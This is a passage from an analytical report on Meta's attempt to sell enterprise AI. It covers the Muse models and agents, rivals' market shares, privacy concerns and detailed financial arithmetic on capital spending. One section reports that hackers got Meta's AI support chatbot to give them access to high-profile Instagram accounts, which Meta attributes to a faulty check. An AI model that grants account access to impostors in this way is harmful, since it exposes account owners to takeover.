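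Microsoft's older business also shows signs of trouble. Paid Microsoft 365 seats for companies grew 5% in the latest quarter, and Hood said weaker sales work had held back both the cheaper E3 office package and products sold separately. Microsoft's salespeople now have to explain seats, bundles and credits to the same customer. Google's business is hard to judge from outside because the company reports rapid growth in spending but not how many seats are paid for or used.

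Google and Microsoft seem well enough established to be considered for almost any project, but far from established enough to make customers buy. OpenAI earned about $5 billion from enterprise customers in the third quarter without owning the office software most of them use. Meta could in principle also sell to enterprises without owning that software, though OpenAI had ChatGPT, which many employees were already using at work.

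### Muse models in rivals' clouds

Google and Microsoft already offer Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta has published. They earn money from the computing power when companies run the model in their clouds. Meta gets wider use of its technology but may receive little or nothing for each request.

Microsoft's revenue from open-source models on Foundry grew tenfold in a year, which suggests that a good free model can find corporate users there. Meta released Muse Spark Open two weeks after the quarter ended, so it did not contribute to that growth.

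Neither company appears to sell the more capable Muse Wonder, though there's no obvious technical reason they couldn't. Microsoft sells models from OpenAI and Anthropic, even though both compete with Copilot. An agreement with Microsoft would make Muse Wonder available to Foundry's 120,000 customers, many of whom could buy it under their existing contracts.

Selling through a cloud provider would reduce Meta's profit on each job. If the $60 agent job from the earlier price comparison costs Meta $30 to run, and the provider keeps a fifth of the price, Meta's profit falls from $30 to $18. If all its customers bought that way, Meta would need two-thirds more jobs to earn the same profit. It might well get them, since it has few corporate customers to lose. But if Muse Wonder ran in Google's or Microsoft's data centres, Meta would also have to trust a competitor with its most valuable weights.

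Nadella said in October that "Meta Muse" was among the agents adopting Microsoft Execution Containers, software that limits what an agent can do on Windows and other systems. He didn't specify whether he meant the Muse agent or Muse Code. He also said Meta had begun using the containers across its own company. The containers connect to Agent 365, so an employer could monitor and restrict Meta's agent with tools it already has. That would fill part of the gap in Meta's product range, but the employer would rely on Microsoft for the controls.

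## What corporate buyers choose, and Meta's obstacles

On Meta's October earnings call, Susan Li argued that enterprise AI was still open to newcomers. "We really don't believe that traditional enterprise companies have this locked down," she said, Estrada reported. Li pointed out that some of the leading sellers did not exist a few years ago and, like Meta, had invested heavily in models.

The data mostly support Li's view of the traditional companies but are less encouraging for Meta, because two AI laboratories receive most of the money companies spend on models.

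### Which vendors companies pay

In September 2026, Anthropic received 55% of what companies spent on models through APIs, up from 40% a year earlier, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). OpenAI's share rose from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Menlo, a venture capital firm, has invested in Anthropic and benefits if people think Anthropic is winning. Its report draws on a Morning Consult survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at US companies, according to 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026).

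Anthropic also ranks first in payment records. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, tracks AI spending at more than 85,000 US businesses. In October, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, as Ramp's economist reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Each business counts once, whether it buys a single subscription or runs thousands of agents. Ramp also measures token spending for a smaller group of customers. In the week to 23 October, Anthropic received 60.5% of that spending, OpenAI 35.1% and Google 1.9%.

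According to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, Ramp's customers are skewed towards technology companies, and its data leave out large companies that manage expenses through providers such as American Express. Ramp acknowledges in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that it probably undercounts Google. A company that uses Gemini through its Workspace plan makes no separate payment for Ramp to record.

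A survey of larger companies, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), instead put OpenAI in the lead, with about 56% of spending on models. Wang, Kahl and Xu work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. Their January report covers 100 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. A research vendor selected the executives without random sampling.

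Each investor's survey therefore ranks the company it invested in first. That is a good reason to be suspicious, but the surveys also differ in when they were done and which companies they cover. Anthropic passed OpenAI among Ramp's customers only in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Menlo's ranking is probably right for companies like Ramp's customers, but there is no equally recent evidence for the very largest companies.

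### What their employees use

Microsoft is much stronger in the software that employees open every day. Okta, whose software signs employees in to their work applications, analysed log-ins at more than 20,000 organisations up to June 2026. It found that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in business accounts in March and in monthly users in April, but had less than half as many accounts as Microsoft 365 and less than a tenth as many monthly users. The comparison favours Microsoft, because someone who opens Microsoft 365 only to read email presumably counts as a user.

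Large companies also tend to favour suppliers they already have. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 65% preferred an established supplier's product when one was available, citing trust, easier purchasing and integration with their existing systems. This preference, recorded in January, is the best evidence against Li, though many companies still bought Anthropic's models later in the year.

The ranking changes again for agent platforms. In August, VentureBeat asked companies which platform they mainly used to coordinate their agents. Of the 162 that named one, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Many companies seem to buy Anthropic's models without building their agents on its platform.

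A month later, VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) put Google first, with 68% of companies using it for AI in production and 41% using OpenAI. The Google figure counts companies that used either Google Cloud or Gemini, so it may include customers running another company's model on Google's computers.

### Anthropic, Amazon and the room left for Meta

Anthropic is Li's strongest example. Founded in 2021, it had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 without an office suite, an advertising business or a cloud of its own (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). The same filing shows a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Anthropic's record is good evidence that companies will buy from a newcomer, but not that selling to them is profitable.

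AI companies entered the corporate market mainly through programming tools. Menlo estimates that annual spending on the AI labs' coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, and that companies built around AI hold 96% of the coding market. Older suppliers are doing better in other areas, with 91% of spending on AI applications for IT departments and 68% in human resources, and both shares are rising.

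Anthropic's position in the market is not secure either. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers can leave at any time. Many already have an alternative, since 81% of the companies in the Andreessen Horowitz survey were using or testing at least three families of models.

Changes in spending can overstate how much corporate buyers switch, though. OpenAI's share of token spending on Ramp fell by nine percentage points in four weeks, but its share of the tokens themselves fell by only three. The average price its customers paid per token dropped by 42% over the same period, so much of OpenAI's apparent loss came from lower prices rather than lost work.

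Amazon earns money from enterprise AI largely by selling other companies' models through its cloud. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models, and Anthropic owes them at least $269 billion for computing power, Rijo reports. A traditional supplier can therefore profit when a customer chooses a newcomer. Rankings of model makers barely reflect Amazon's role, and Okta's data exclude models that companies use through cloud platforms.

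Amazon already offers Muse Spark Open and could also become a useful sales channel for Meta's other models. But Meta may not need a cloud provider to reassure buyers. About 80% of the companies in the Andreessen Horowitz survey were comfortable using models hosted by the labs that developed them, compared with 40% in March 2024.

A bigger problem for Meta is that three companies take nearly all API spending. Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together took 95%, up from 88% a year earlier.

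Meta's older Llama models accounted for 7% of US companies' spending on open models, and open models for only 4% of their spending on all models. Llama's share of the total was therefore about 0.3%, and much of that would have gone to the companies that host Llama rather than to Meta. Llama has clearly lost ground since mid-2025, when it had 9% of companies' AI usage (Menlo Ventures, 2025), although usage and spending are different measures.

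Menlo's survey ended on 26 September, two days before Meta announced its enterprise unit and more than two weeks before it released Muse Wonder. The results show how weak Meta's starting position was, but they don't cover sales of its new products.

The growth of SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, is somewhat encouraging for Meta. The share of Ramp's customers paying SpaceXAI rose from 4.1% in September to 6.3% in October. Kharazian attributes the rise to its coding product and a popular consumer agent, and says it has an immense advantage in computing power. Meta also has a coding agent, a consumer agent and a great deal of computing power. Ramp's September table gave no figure for Meta, although it listed DeepSeek at 0.3% and Mistral at 0.2%.

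### What the four companies offer

The table compares Meta with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. "Not published" means Meta has not yet announced that detail about a version of the Muse agent for employers. The rivals' data terms are their standard terms for business customers as of 2025.

| | Meta | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it sells | Muse API, Muse Code, Meta Business Agent, Muse agent | ChatGPT for employers, API, Codex, Frontier, Presence | Gemini Enterprise, Gemini in Workspace, an agent platform, cloud computing | Copilot, Copilot Studio, Foundry, Agent 365, cloud computing |
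| Basis of charge | Tokens and subscriptions. Muse agent for employers: not published | Seats and tokens; individual quotes for Presence; no public price for Frontier | Seats, the Workspace price, cloud usage | Seats, bundles, credits, cloud usage |
| Existing relationship | Advertisers; businesses on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram | Employees who already use ChatGPT | Workspace and Google Cloud customers | Microsoft 365 and Azure customers |
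| Administrator controls | Rules and system connections for Meta Business Agent. Muse agent for employers: not published | Identity, permissions and logs for each agent | Central governance of agents | Accounts, permissions and audits for agents |
| Use of customer data | Meta may train on contributor-tier data. Muse agent for employers: not published | No training on business data by default | No training on Workspace data without permission | No training of foundation models on Microsoft 365 data |

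A developer who wants only the Muse API can find its price and start work the same day. The gaps matter more to an employer that wants to give all its staff an agent, because it can't yet compare Meta's offer with Copilot.

### Learning to sell to large companies

In July, Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked how much of the enterprise opportunity Meta could reach through its existing advertising sales operation. Zuckerberg replied that the wider enterprise business would require "somewhat of a new muscle", according to Meta's transcript. A shop can buy an advertisement online in minutes, while a bank may need months of security reviews and contract negotiations before it gives a new supplier access to its records.

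Meta's answer is the Enterprise Solutions team it set up in May. PYMNTS reported that under Gleit's memo, product managers lead the work with each customer, data engineers prepare the customer's data for Meta's AI, and software engineers connect Meta's products to the customer's existing systems.

Gleit also wants "repeatable playbooks and tooling", so that a tenth customer takes less work than the first. Palantir built its business on this kind of on-site engineering over two decades, and Meta's rivals have now adopted it. In May, Anthropic formed a venture with Wall Street firms to do similar work. Salesforce has committed to 1,000 such engineers and Microsoft plans 6,000, so Meta will have to compete for experienced people as well as customers.

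Reuters adds that part of these engineers' job is to deal with a customer's internal politics. Desai should help with this, because he spent years at ServiceNow developing products for the departments that approve such purchases. But a cautious buyer will also want to speak to a similar company that already uses the product, and Meta named no such customer when it launched the unit.

Meta can at least cite its own experience. Zuckerberg said the company was building coding and productivity tools partly because it needed them itself, and with about 75,000 employees in June, it could test them on a large scale. But Meta still buys AI from other companies, and it listed the cost of third-party tokens among the reasons its expenses rose in both the second and third quarters.

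### The memory of Workplace

Meta has tried to sell office software before. In 2016 it launched Workplace, a version of Facebook for employers that competed with Slack and Microsoft Teams. PYMNTS writes that Workplace suffered from concerns about data security and did not connect well with companies' other software.

The closure took two years, although PYMNTS dates it to 2026. Meta announced it in May 2024, saying it wanted to focus on AI. It ended normal service in August 2025 and gave customers until the end of May 2026 to download their data. Meta told staff about Enterprise Solutions that same month.

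Customers had more than a year to move off Workplace, but a company that had trained thousands of employees on it still had to retrain them on another supplier's product. That company may reasonably ask whether Meta will still want to sell enterprise AI in 2030.

Zuckerberg has given the new unit more prominence, but that doesn't commit Meta to keeping it running. The products give customers better protection, since they can easily move a program that uses the Muse API to another supplier. A company that runs Muse Spark Open on its own computers could keep using it even if Meta stopped developing it.

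Meta Business Agent offers less protection, because it works inside Meta's apps. If Meta withdrew it, a company could move its price lists and instructions to another vendor's agent but would have to rebuild the connections to its booking system.

### Trusting Meta with company data

Meta also has to overcome its reputation on privacy. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined the company, then called Facebook, $5 billion for privacy violations. In the latest quarter Meta took a $9.9 billion charge for an agreement with state attorneys general, which won't help its image even if the agreement has little to do with corporate data. Meta's advertising business is a more direct concern, because a retailer might worry that its sales records could help Meta sell advertisements to the retailer's competitors.

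Zuckerberg said in July that Meta planned to make "strong privacy and security a fundamental part" of its agents. Meta's AI assistant already had an incognito mode that prevents even Meta from seeing the conversation, and Meta plans to extend this protection to the Muse agent with Muse Confidential VM. This is stronger than a promise not to look, because it doesn't depend on Meta's staff keeping the promise.

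In ordinary use of the API, a company relies more on the contract. It can avoid the contributor tier by paying the standard price, but its lawyers will still want to know how long Meta keeps prompts, which employees can read them and whether the advertising business can use them. They would ask any supplier the same questions, but they may be slower to accept Meta's answers.

Companies sometimes accept terms they dislike. Anthropic annoyed some customers when it told them it had to keep data from its Fable model for 30 days, Сизов reports. The share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic has risen slightly since then. Meta would probably need a model as good as Anthropic's for customers to accept unpopular terms from it, and it doesn't have one on its API yet.

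### The Instagram takeovers

At the start of June, hackers got Meta's AI support chatbot to give them access to high-profile Instagram accounts. Reuters asked Gleit about it on 3 June, the day Meta introduced its Business Agent. She said Meta was still investigating but had traced the problem to a faulty "technical check" in the support system. "It wasn't the agent," she said, adding that people found the fault because they were using the agent.

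The distinction helps engineers choose the right repair. If the check was supposed to confirm that someone owned an account, the check needed fixing, because retraining the chatbot to be more suspicious would have left the fault in place.

Corporate buyers may find the explanation less comforting. Many old systems have weak checks that cause little trouble because experienced employees work around them. For instance, the billing software at the phone company discussed earlier might let any support worker change a customer's bank details, on the assumption that the worker has already confirmed who is calling. A careful worker always does this, but an agent connected to the same software might not, and fraudsters who discovered the gap could try to exploit it on thousands of accounts in a night.

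If Gleit is right, a company has to test its own systems before it connects an agent to them, even systems that have worked well for years. That applies to agents from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft too. But Meta missed the fault even though it was connecting its own chatbot to its own support system and had full access to the engineers who understood both. Its engineers will know much less about a customer's billing software.

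### Agents built for individuals

The research firm Gartner raised a related concern in January, shortly after Meta agreed to buy Manus, a maker of AI agents. Gartner's *Meta’s Manus Acquisition Reveals Why Prosumer-Built AI Agents Are Not Yet Ready* (2026) argues that such agents are spreading among "prosumers", people who buy professional-quality tools for themselves. The agents' makers design them for rapid change and uncertain results, which conflicts with how large companies control risk. Gartner warns executives that an agent's popularity does not show it is ready for corporate use.

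Gartner published the note eight months before Meta released the Muse agent, but the warning still applies to Meta's best number, the more than 10 million people who set up a Muse agent in its first six weeks. Those people chose the agent for themselves and can forgive an occasional mistake with a restaurant booking, whereas a company's head of risk is responsible for what 10,000 employees' agents do with other people's money.

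Meta's pace of development shows how the two approaches conflict. The company released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July and three more models by 12 October. A bank that began an eight-week test of Muse Spark 1.1 on its release day would have finished on 3 September, the day after Meta released Muse Spark 1.3. The bank will always be behind if it tests every new model before using it, but if it skips the tests, its agents may behave differently from the ones it approved.

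Developers who use the API can choose a model and keep using it for as long as Meta offers it. A corporate Muse agent would need a similar option, along with the employer controls that Meta has yet to announce. Meta's engineers could build both, but the work is slow, and the consumer product didn't require it.

### Advertisers and WhatsApp businesses

Meta's main advantage is its ties to advertisers and to businesses on WhatsApp. By July, 9 million small businesses were using at least one of its AI tools to make ads. Subscriptions and WhatsApp's paid messaging helped raise Meta's non-advertising revenue from its apps to $1 billion in the second quarter, up 73% from a year earlier.

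These relationships are mainly with marketing and sales staff. A marketing manager knows Meta as a supplier that brings in customers. She can try Meta Business Agent on the company's WhatsApp number using a budget she already controls, and judge the results by counting enquiries and sales. The IT department may have no dealings with Meta. It has to protect the company's systems and keep them running, so it will ask about accounts, logs and security audits before it asks about sales.

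Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Customer support accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian thinks companies may be introducing chatbots for customer service, a job that suits cheaper, faster models. That is good news for Meta, because Muse Ember is cheap and Meta Business Agent already does this kind of work.

Most of the businesses Meta deals with are also small, but Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. Most of that 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The median business on Ramp that pays for AI spends $16.32 per employee a month, or about $82 for a business with five employees.

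Meta's easiest route into a larger company may therefore start with marketing. The phone company's marketing team could put Meta Business Agent on WhatsApp to answer questions about tariffs. Customers would soon ask about their bills too, and the agent would need access to the billing system to answer. The marketing manager could show the IT department how many enquiries the agent was already handling, but she couldn't approve the connection herself.

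## Whether enterprise sales could pay for Meta's AI spending

Even a successful enterprise business would cover only a small part of Meta's AI spending in the next few years. Meta expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, and it has to earn most of that back through advertising.

### The third-quarter accounts

Meta (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue rose 26% from a year earlier to $64.6 billion, while costs rose 68% to $51.6 billion. Operating margin, the share of revenue left after those costs, fell from 40% to 20%. The table's cash flow and capital expenditure figures for the two third quarters come from *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

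| $ billion | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 51.2 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| Costs and expenses | 30.7 | 42.0 | 51.6 |
| Operating income | 20.5 | 18.8 | 13.0 |
| Operating margin | 40% | 31% | 20% |
| Capital expenditure | 19.4 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 10.6 | 0.8 | −2.1 |

A legal settlement accounts for about 15 of the 20 percentage points that Meta's operating margin lost. In August Meta settled with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health, and it took a $9.89 billion charge in the third quarter, Veiga reported. Without the charge, operating income would have been $22.9 billion and the margin about 35%. The other five points came from the rest of Meta's costs, which grew 36% while revenue grew 26%.

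The legal charge does not look like a one-off. Meta had already taken $2.4 billion of legal charges in the second quarter. According to Gerut, it will pay the states about $18 billion over the next decade, depending on cooperation from TikTok and YouTube. Hours before Meta published its results, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica data privacy scandal. Meta plans to appeal.

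Operating income fell, but net income more than tripled to $9.9 billion because a one-time tax charge of nearly $16 billion had reduced the year-earlier figure.

### Cash, debt and new shares

Capital expenditure reduces cash before it reduces profit. If Meta buys a server for $550,000 and expects to use it for 5.5 years, it pays the full price at once but records a cost of $100,000 a year, called depreciation. Most of the cost of this year's data centres will therefore reduce profits in later years, while free cash flow already reflects what Meta has paid.

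Meta's free cash flow was $12.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $784 million in the second and minus $2.1 billion in the third. Its operations brought in about $33 billion in cash in the third quarter, 9% more than a year earlier, but capital expenditure grew 80% over the same period. The settlement with the states probably contributed little to the shortfall, since Meta will pay it over many years.

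Free cash flow should be worse in the fourth quarter. Meta spent about $86 billion in the first nine months, so it would have to spend $49 billion in the last three to reach the bottom of its forecast and $59 billion to reach the top. It expects fourth-quarter revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion. If about half of that becomes operating cash flow, as in the previous two quarters, free cash flow would be between minus $10 billion and minus $22 billion. Some of the spending may slip into 2027, though. Third-quarter capital expenditure was about $6 billion below investors' expectations, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

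Meta can afford a shortfall of that size for a while. Eastmoney's *Meta预计2026年资本开支最高1450亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, reports that the company had about $82 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September. That was down from $90 billion in June. But Meta has been borrowing to maintain this reserve. Meta (2026) lists long-term debt of $83.7 billion at the end of June, up from $58.7 billion six months earlier. The company also bought back no shares in the first half of 2026, after buying back $22.9 billion in the first half of 2025.

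Meta is also looking for partners to share construction costs. On 28 July it announced a venture with the investment firm BlackRock to develop a one-gigawatt data centre in El Paso, Texas. A partner's money reduces what Meta pays up front, but partners expect a return, so Meta usually pays for the building over time instead. Capital expenditure can therefore understate what a company has committed to AI. It also excludes the computing power Meta rents from other companies' clouds, which is an operating expense. Li named these rentals as one reason infrastructure costs rose in the second quarter.

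In October Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares, Class C. Shareholders will receive one for each share they already own. This distribution raises no money, but Meta can later sell more Class C shares for cash, pay employees with them or use them to buy other companies. Each existing share would then carry a smaller claim on Meta's profits.

Meta had another reason for creating the shares. In a securities filing quoted by The Straits Times, it warned that Zuckerberg's voting power could fall to about 53% or lower if he had to sell shares to pay a proposed California tax on billionaires. He could sell Class C shares to raise the money without giving up votes. The new class is therefore weak evidence that Meta urgently needs cash.

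### How AI spending pays off in advertising

Google and Microsoft also spend heavily on data centres, but they rent much of their computing power to customers. Both have more than $500 billion of unfulfilled orders, so customers have already committed to pay for a good part of what they are building.

Meta has announced no comparable backlog and uses most of its computing power itself. A new server brings in money only if it increases time spent on Instagram, makes ads more effective or runs a paid product.

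There is good evidence that AI makes Meta's ads work better. On the July call, Meta described a new system that uses language models to predict the best ad for a person from the content of ads and the person's preferences, instead of scoring every possible ad separately. Li said that several improvements to Meta's models had together raised clicks on Facebook ads by 8.3% and conversions (actions the advertiser wants, such as purchases) by 15.7%.

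Suppose a shoe shop makes $20 on each sale, and one in 100 people who click on its ad buys shoes. Each click is then worth 20 cents. If better matching raises the number of buyers per click by 15%, a click is worth 23 cents, and the shop can afford to bid more for it. Other advertisers can do the same, which pushes up prices across the auction.

Meta's average price per ad rose 14% in the third quarter, and the number of ads shown rose 10%, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Advertising revenue grew 26% to $63.1 billion.

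AI doesn't account for all of that growth. Li also cited a stronger economy and favourable exchange rates in the second quarter, and better economic conditions again in the third. Meta's automated advertising tools, Advantage+, had reached $75 billion in annualised revenue by July, but that figure is even weaker evidence of AI's effect, because many of the advertisers using them would have bought ads on Facebook and Instagram anyway.

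The effect on profit is also much smaller than the effect on revenue. Meta's third-quarter revenue was $13.4 billion higher than a year earlier, but excluding the legal charge, its operating income rose only $2.3 billion because costs rose by about $11 billion. Some of the added spending went into models and agents that have hardly begun to earn money, so advertising alone is probably doing better than this comparison suggests.

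### How much Meta would need to sell

If Meta spends $140 billion in 2026, the middle of its forecast, and depreciates it evenly over 5.5 years, the yearly cost would be about $25.5 billion. That roughly equals the depreciation and amortisation Meta was already recording on all its assets, which was $6.4 billion in the second quarter, or about $25.6 billion at an annual rate.

Suppose also that Meta wants enterprise AI to cover a tenth of this cost, and that it keeps half of each dollar of sales after paying for electricity, sales staff, engineers and support. This 50% margin excludes the cost of data centres and chips, which the sales are meant to help cover. Meta would need about $2.55 billion a year in profit, which would take about $5.1 billion in sales. At $30 a month per employee, the launch price of Microsoft 365 Copilot, that is about 14 million seats.

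Microsoft took more than two years to sell its first 15 million Copilot seats, and it was selling to companies that already used its office software. Meta would need almost as many seats to cover a tenth of one year's spending.

Meta could also reach $5.1 billion a year through Meta Business Agent. At 4 cents a message, that would take about 127 billion messages. If the million businesses that used the agent in July sent all of them, each would have to send about 350 a day. A shop that has ten conversations a day, with five replies in each, would send 50.

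The next table varies the two least certain assumptions. Each cell shows the yearly sales needed to cover a tenth of the write-off, with the number of $30 seats in brackets.

| Years of use | Yearly write-off | 30% margin | 50% margin | 70% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $46.7bn | $15.6bn (43m) | $9.3bn (26m) | $6.7bn (19m) |
| 4 | $35.0bn | $11.7bn (32m) | $7.0bn (19m) | $5.0bn (14m) |
| 5.5 | $25.5bn | $8.5bn (24m) | $5.1bn (14m) | $3.6bn (10m) |
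| 8 | $17.5bn | $5.8bn (16m) | $3.5bn (10m) | $2.5bn (7m) |

AI chips can lose much of their value within a few years if newer ones do the same work with less electricity, whereas a data-centre building may last for decades. Margins could be low at first because on-site engineers are expensive and Meta has few customers to spread the cost across. If the chips lasted three years and the margin was 30%, Meta would need 43 million seats, well above the 30 million Copilot seats Microsoft reported in July.

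The table also leaves out the cost of borrowing. If Meta borrowed the whole $140 billion at 5%, it would pay $7 billion of interest in the first year. Covering a tenth of that would take another $1.4 billion of sales at a 50% margin.

Meta's existing business outside advertising is smaller than the $5.1 billion target. Its apps earned $1 billion of "other revenue" in the second quarter, or about $4 billion a year, and most of it was not enterprise AI.

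Meta's revenue excluding advertising, which includes sales of smart glasses, rose only slightly, from $1.44 billion in the second quarter to about $1.5 billion in the third, even though the Muse API was on sale for most of the third quarter and Meta began charging for its Business Agent on 1 August. Neither product can have brought in much compared with $5.1 billion a year. Meta has not reported separately what it earns from Muse models or agents, according to EconoTimes.

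Meta would need $51 billion of enterprise sales a year to cover the whole $25.5 billion at a 50% margin. That is about equal to OpenAI's current annualized revenue from all its customers, including consumers.

Small changes elsewhere in Meta's business could have the same effect as the 14 million seats. Advertising revenue is about $252 billion a year, so a 1% increase would bring in about $2.5 billion. If that increase came from matching ads to users better in the spaces where Meta already shows them, most of it would be profit. Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's glasses and virtual reality headsets, lost $4.6 billion in the second quarter. Cutting its losses by about a seventh would also save roughly $2.5 billion a year, although Meta plans to spend some of any savings there on AI.

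These comparisons make enterprise AI look like a poor reason to spend $140 billion, but Meta isn't building data centres mainly for enterprise customers. If it needs most of the capacity for advertising and its own products anyway, enterprise sales only have to earn more than Meta could from the best other use of the same chips.

### Competing uses for the same chips

Meta doesn't have enough computing power for everything it wants to do. In July Li said that even the core business could still profitably use more, and she expected the shortage to last for the foreseeable future. Meta can't use the same chip to process a bank's request through the Muse API and select advertisements at the same time.

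| Use | How Meta earns money from it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Higher prices and more ads shown | Each further improvement may bring a smaller gain |
| Training models | Only through the products that use them | The finished model may be worse than its rivals |
| Consumer agents | Fees from sellers, and subscriptions | Running the agents may cost more than users bring in |
| Selling model access | A charge per token | Too few customers, or falling prices |
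| Renting out capacity | Regular payments under a contract | The tenant may be a competitor, and may not renew |

Suppose Meta moves a group of chips from advertising to the API and earns $1.2 billion in profit from business customers. If the same chips would have earned $1 billion by improving ads, Meta is only $200 million better off. Reporting only the $1.2 billion would make the new business look six times as valuable as it is.

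Meta doesn't publish how it divides its chips among these uses. Zuckerberg told analysts in July that a substantial amount went to training and the rest was spread over existing and new products. Training is the hardest use to evaluate because the same Muse model might label videos for Instagram, run a consumer's shopping agent and answer a developer's request. If Meta would train the model for its own apps anyway, each enterprise sale has to cover only the cost of running it. OpenAI and Anthropic have no advertising business of Meta's size to spread training costs over.

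### Selling intelligence or renting out chips

In July Zuckerberg said that Meta was receiving many offers for its computing power at "a meaningful premium over what we paid". He still preferred to use most of it for Meta's own models because he expected a higher margin from selling intelligence.

An invented example shows when he would be right. Suppose a chip costs Meta $2 an hour to own and run, and another company will rent it for $3, so renting it out makes a profit of $1 an hour. If Meta instead uses the chip to run a Muse model, and paid requests keep it busy the whole time, it produces $8 worth of tokens an hour, for a profit of $6.

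But few services are busy all day. If customers keep the chip busy half the time, it brings in $4 and earns $2 after costs, which is more than Meta would get from renting it out. At three-eighths of the time it earns $1, the same as the rent, and at a quarter it earns nothing. If competition halves the price of tokens, Meta has to keep the chip busy three-quarters of the time to match the rent.

The higher margin therefore depends on keeping the chips busy. Meta has an advantage over companies that only sell models because it can give idle chips other work. If corporate requests slow at night, the chips could label Instagram videos or help train the next model. This makes low API demand much less costly, as long as Meta can move work between its systems quickly.

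Renting out spare computing power is safer in the short run. Bloomberg reported at the start of July that Meta was building a cloud business to do this, according to *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026). The business would compete with Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Later that month The New York Times reported that Meta was in talks to lease computing power to Anthropic. The News International's *Meta, Anthropic seek $10 billion AI compute lease deal* (2026) describes a two-year agreement with monthly payments, worth more than $10 billion. Milwaukee Sun's *Meta in talks to lease AI computing power to Anthropic* cites the same newspaper but puts the value at up to $10 billion. The talks were at an early stage, and it is unclear whether they led to a contract.

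At $5 billion a year, that one customer would bring in about as much revenue as 14 million seats, without Meta having to persuade any office workers to use its agent. Such a deal is also realistic for Anthropic, which was already paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* (Constantin, 2026).

But Meta's models also have to beat Anthropic's, and Anthropic could use Meta's chips to serve the corporate customers Desai is trying to win. The lease would also end after two years, well before Meta finished writing off the chips in the 5.5-year example. Meta would then have to lease the older chips to someone else or use them itself, possibly when computing power was no longer scarce.

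Meta has been buying computing capacity from others while it considers renting out its own. In June it signed deals with the data-centre company Crusoe for about 1.6 gigawatts of computing power at sites in Texas and Missouri (Stan, 2026, *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe*). When Douglas Anmuth of JPMorgan asked about this in July, Zuckerberg replied that there was nowhere near enough computing power to meet demand.

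Timing could explain why Meta would sell computing capacity while also buying it. Li said that capacity available soon was worth more than capacity available later, so Meta might lease out its current chips at a high price and replace them when its new sites open. This would work well if the shortage eased slowly, but it could leave Meta short of computing power just as demand for its own agents grew.

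Li described renting out capacity as one way to fund construction while keeping "the compute when we need it". Short leases suit that plan better than long ones, but they make the income less dependable, so lenders and shareholders would have less reason to count on it when Meta plans its next data centre.

### The tokens Meta buys from other companies

Meta can also save money by using its own models instead of its rivals'. It hasn't said how much it spends on tokens from other companies' models, but the cost was large enough for Meta to mention alongside staff pay, data centres and legal charges.

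Savings of this kind affect profit more directly than sales do. If Meta sells $100 million of enterprise AI at a 50% margin, it keeps $50 million. If it replaces $100 million of purchased tokens with its own models at a cost of $30 million, it saves $70 million. Internal use also requires no salespeople or security reviews, and Meta's programmers can report faults to the people who build Muse Code.

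To cover a tenth of the yearly write-off, Meta would have to save $2.55 billion a year on outside tokens. It had 66,775 employees at the end of September, so it would have to cut this spending by about $38,000 per employee, even if its own models cost nothing to run. A programmer who keeps several agents working all day might use that much, but the average employee almost certainly doesn't.

Replacing outside tokens also uses Meta's scarce chips, and it could cost more than it saves if the replacement is worse. If a programmer who costs $300,000 a year becomes 5% less productive, Meta loses $15,000 of work, which is more than a $10,000 saving on tokens. This is a real risk for difficult programming because Muse Wonder trails the leading models, but less so for simple, repetitive work.

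Muse models may save more inside Meta's apps. Li said in October that Meta had begun using them to work out what posts, videos and ads are about. In offline tests, they performed better than Meta's earlier systems and cost over 80% less per item processed, EconoTimes reports. Meta did not say whether it had achieved the same savings in live use. If it can, it could use the freed chips to serve customers or improve advertising without new construction.

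### Li's forecast and the 2027 budget

According to Estrada, Li said on the October call that Meta hoped enterprise AI would become a "new diversified recurring revenue stream" over several years, with several ways to charge for it.

Li was expressing a hope and gave no sales forecast or revenue target. Diversification is the best-supported part of that hope. If a recession cut advertising revenue by 10%, Meta would lose about $25 billion a year. Enterprise sales of $5.1 billion would replace about a fifth of that loss, provided companies didn't cut their AI budgets at the same time.

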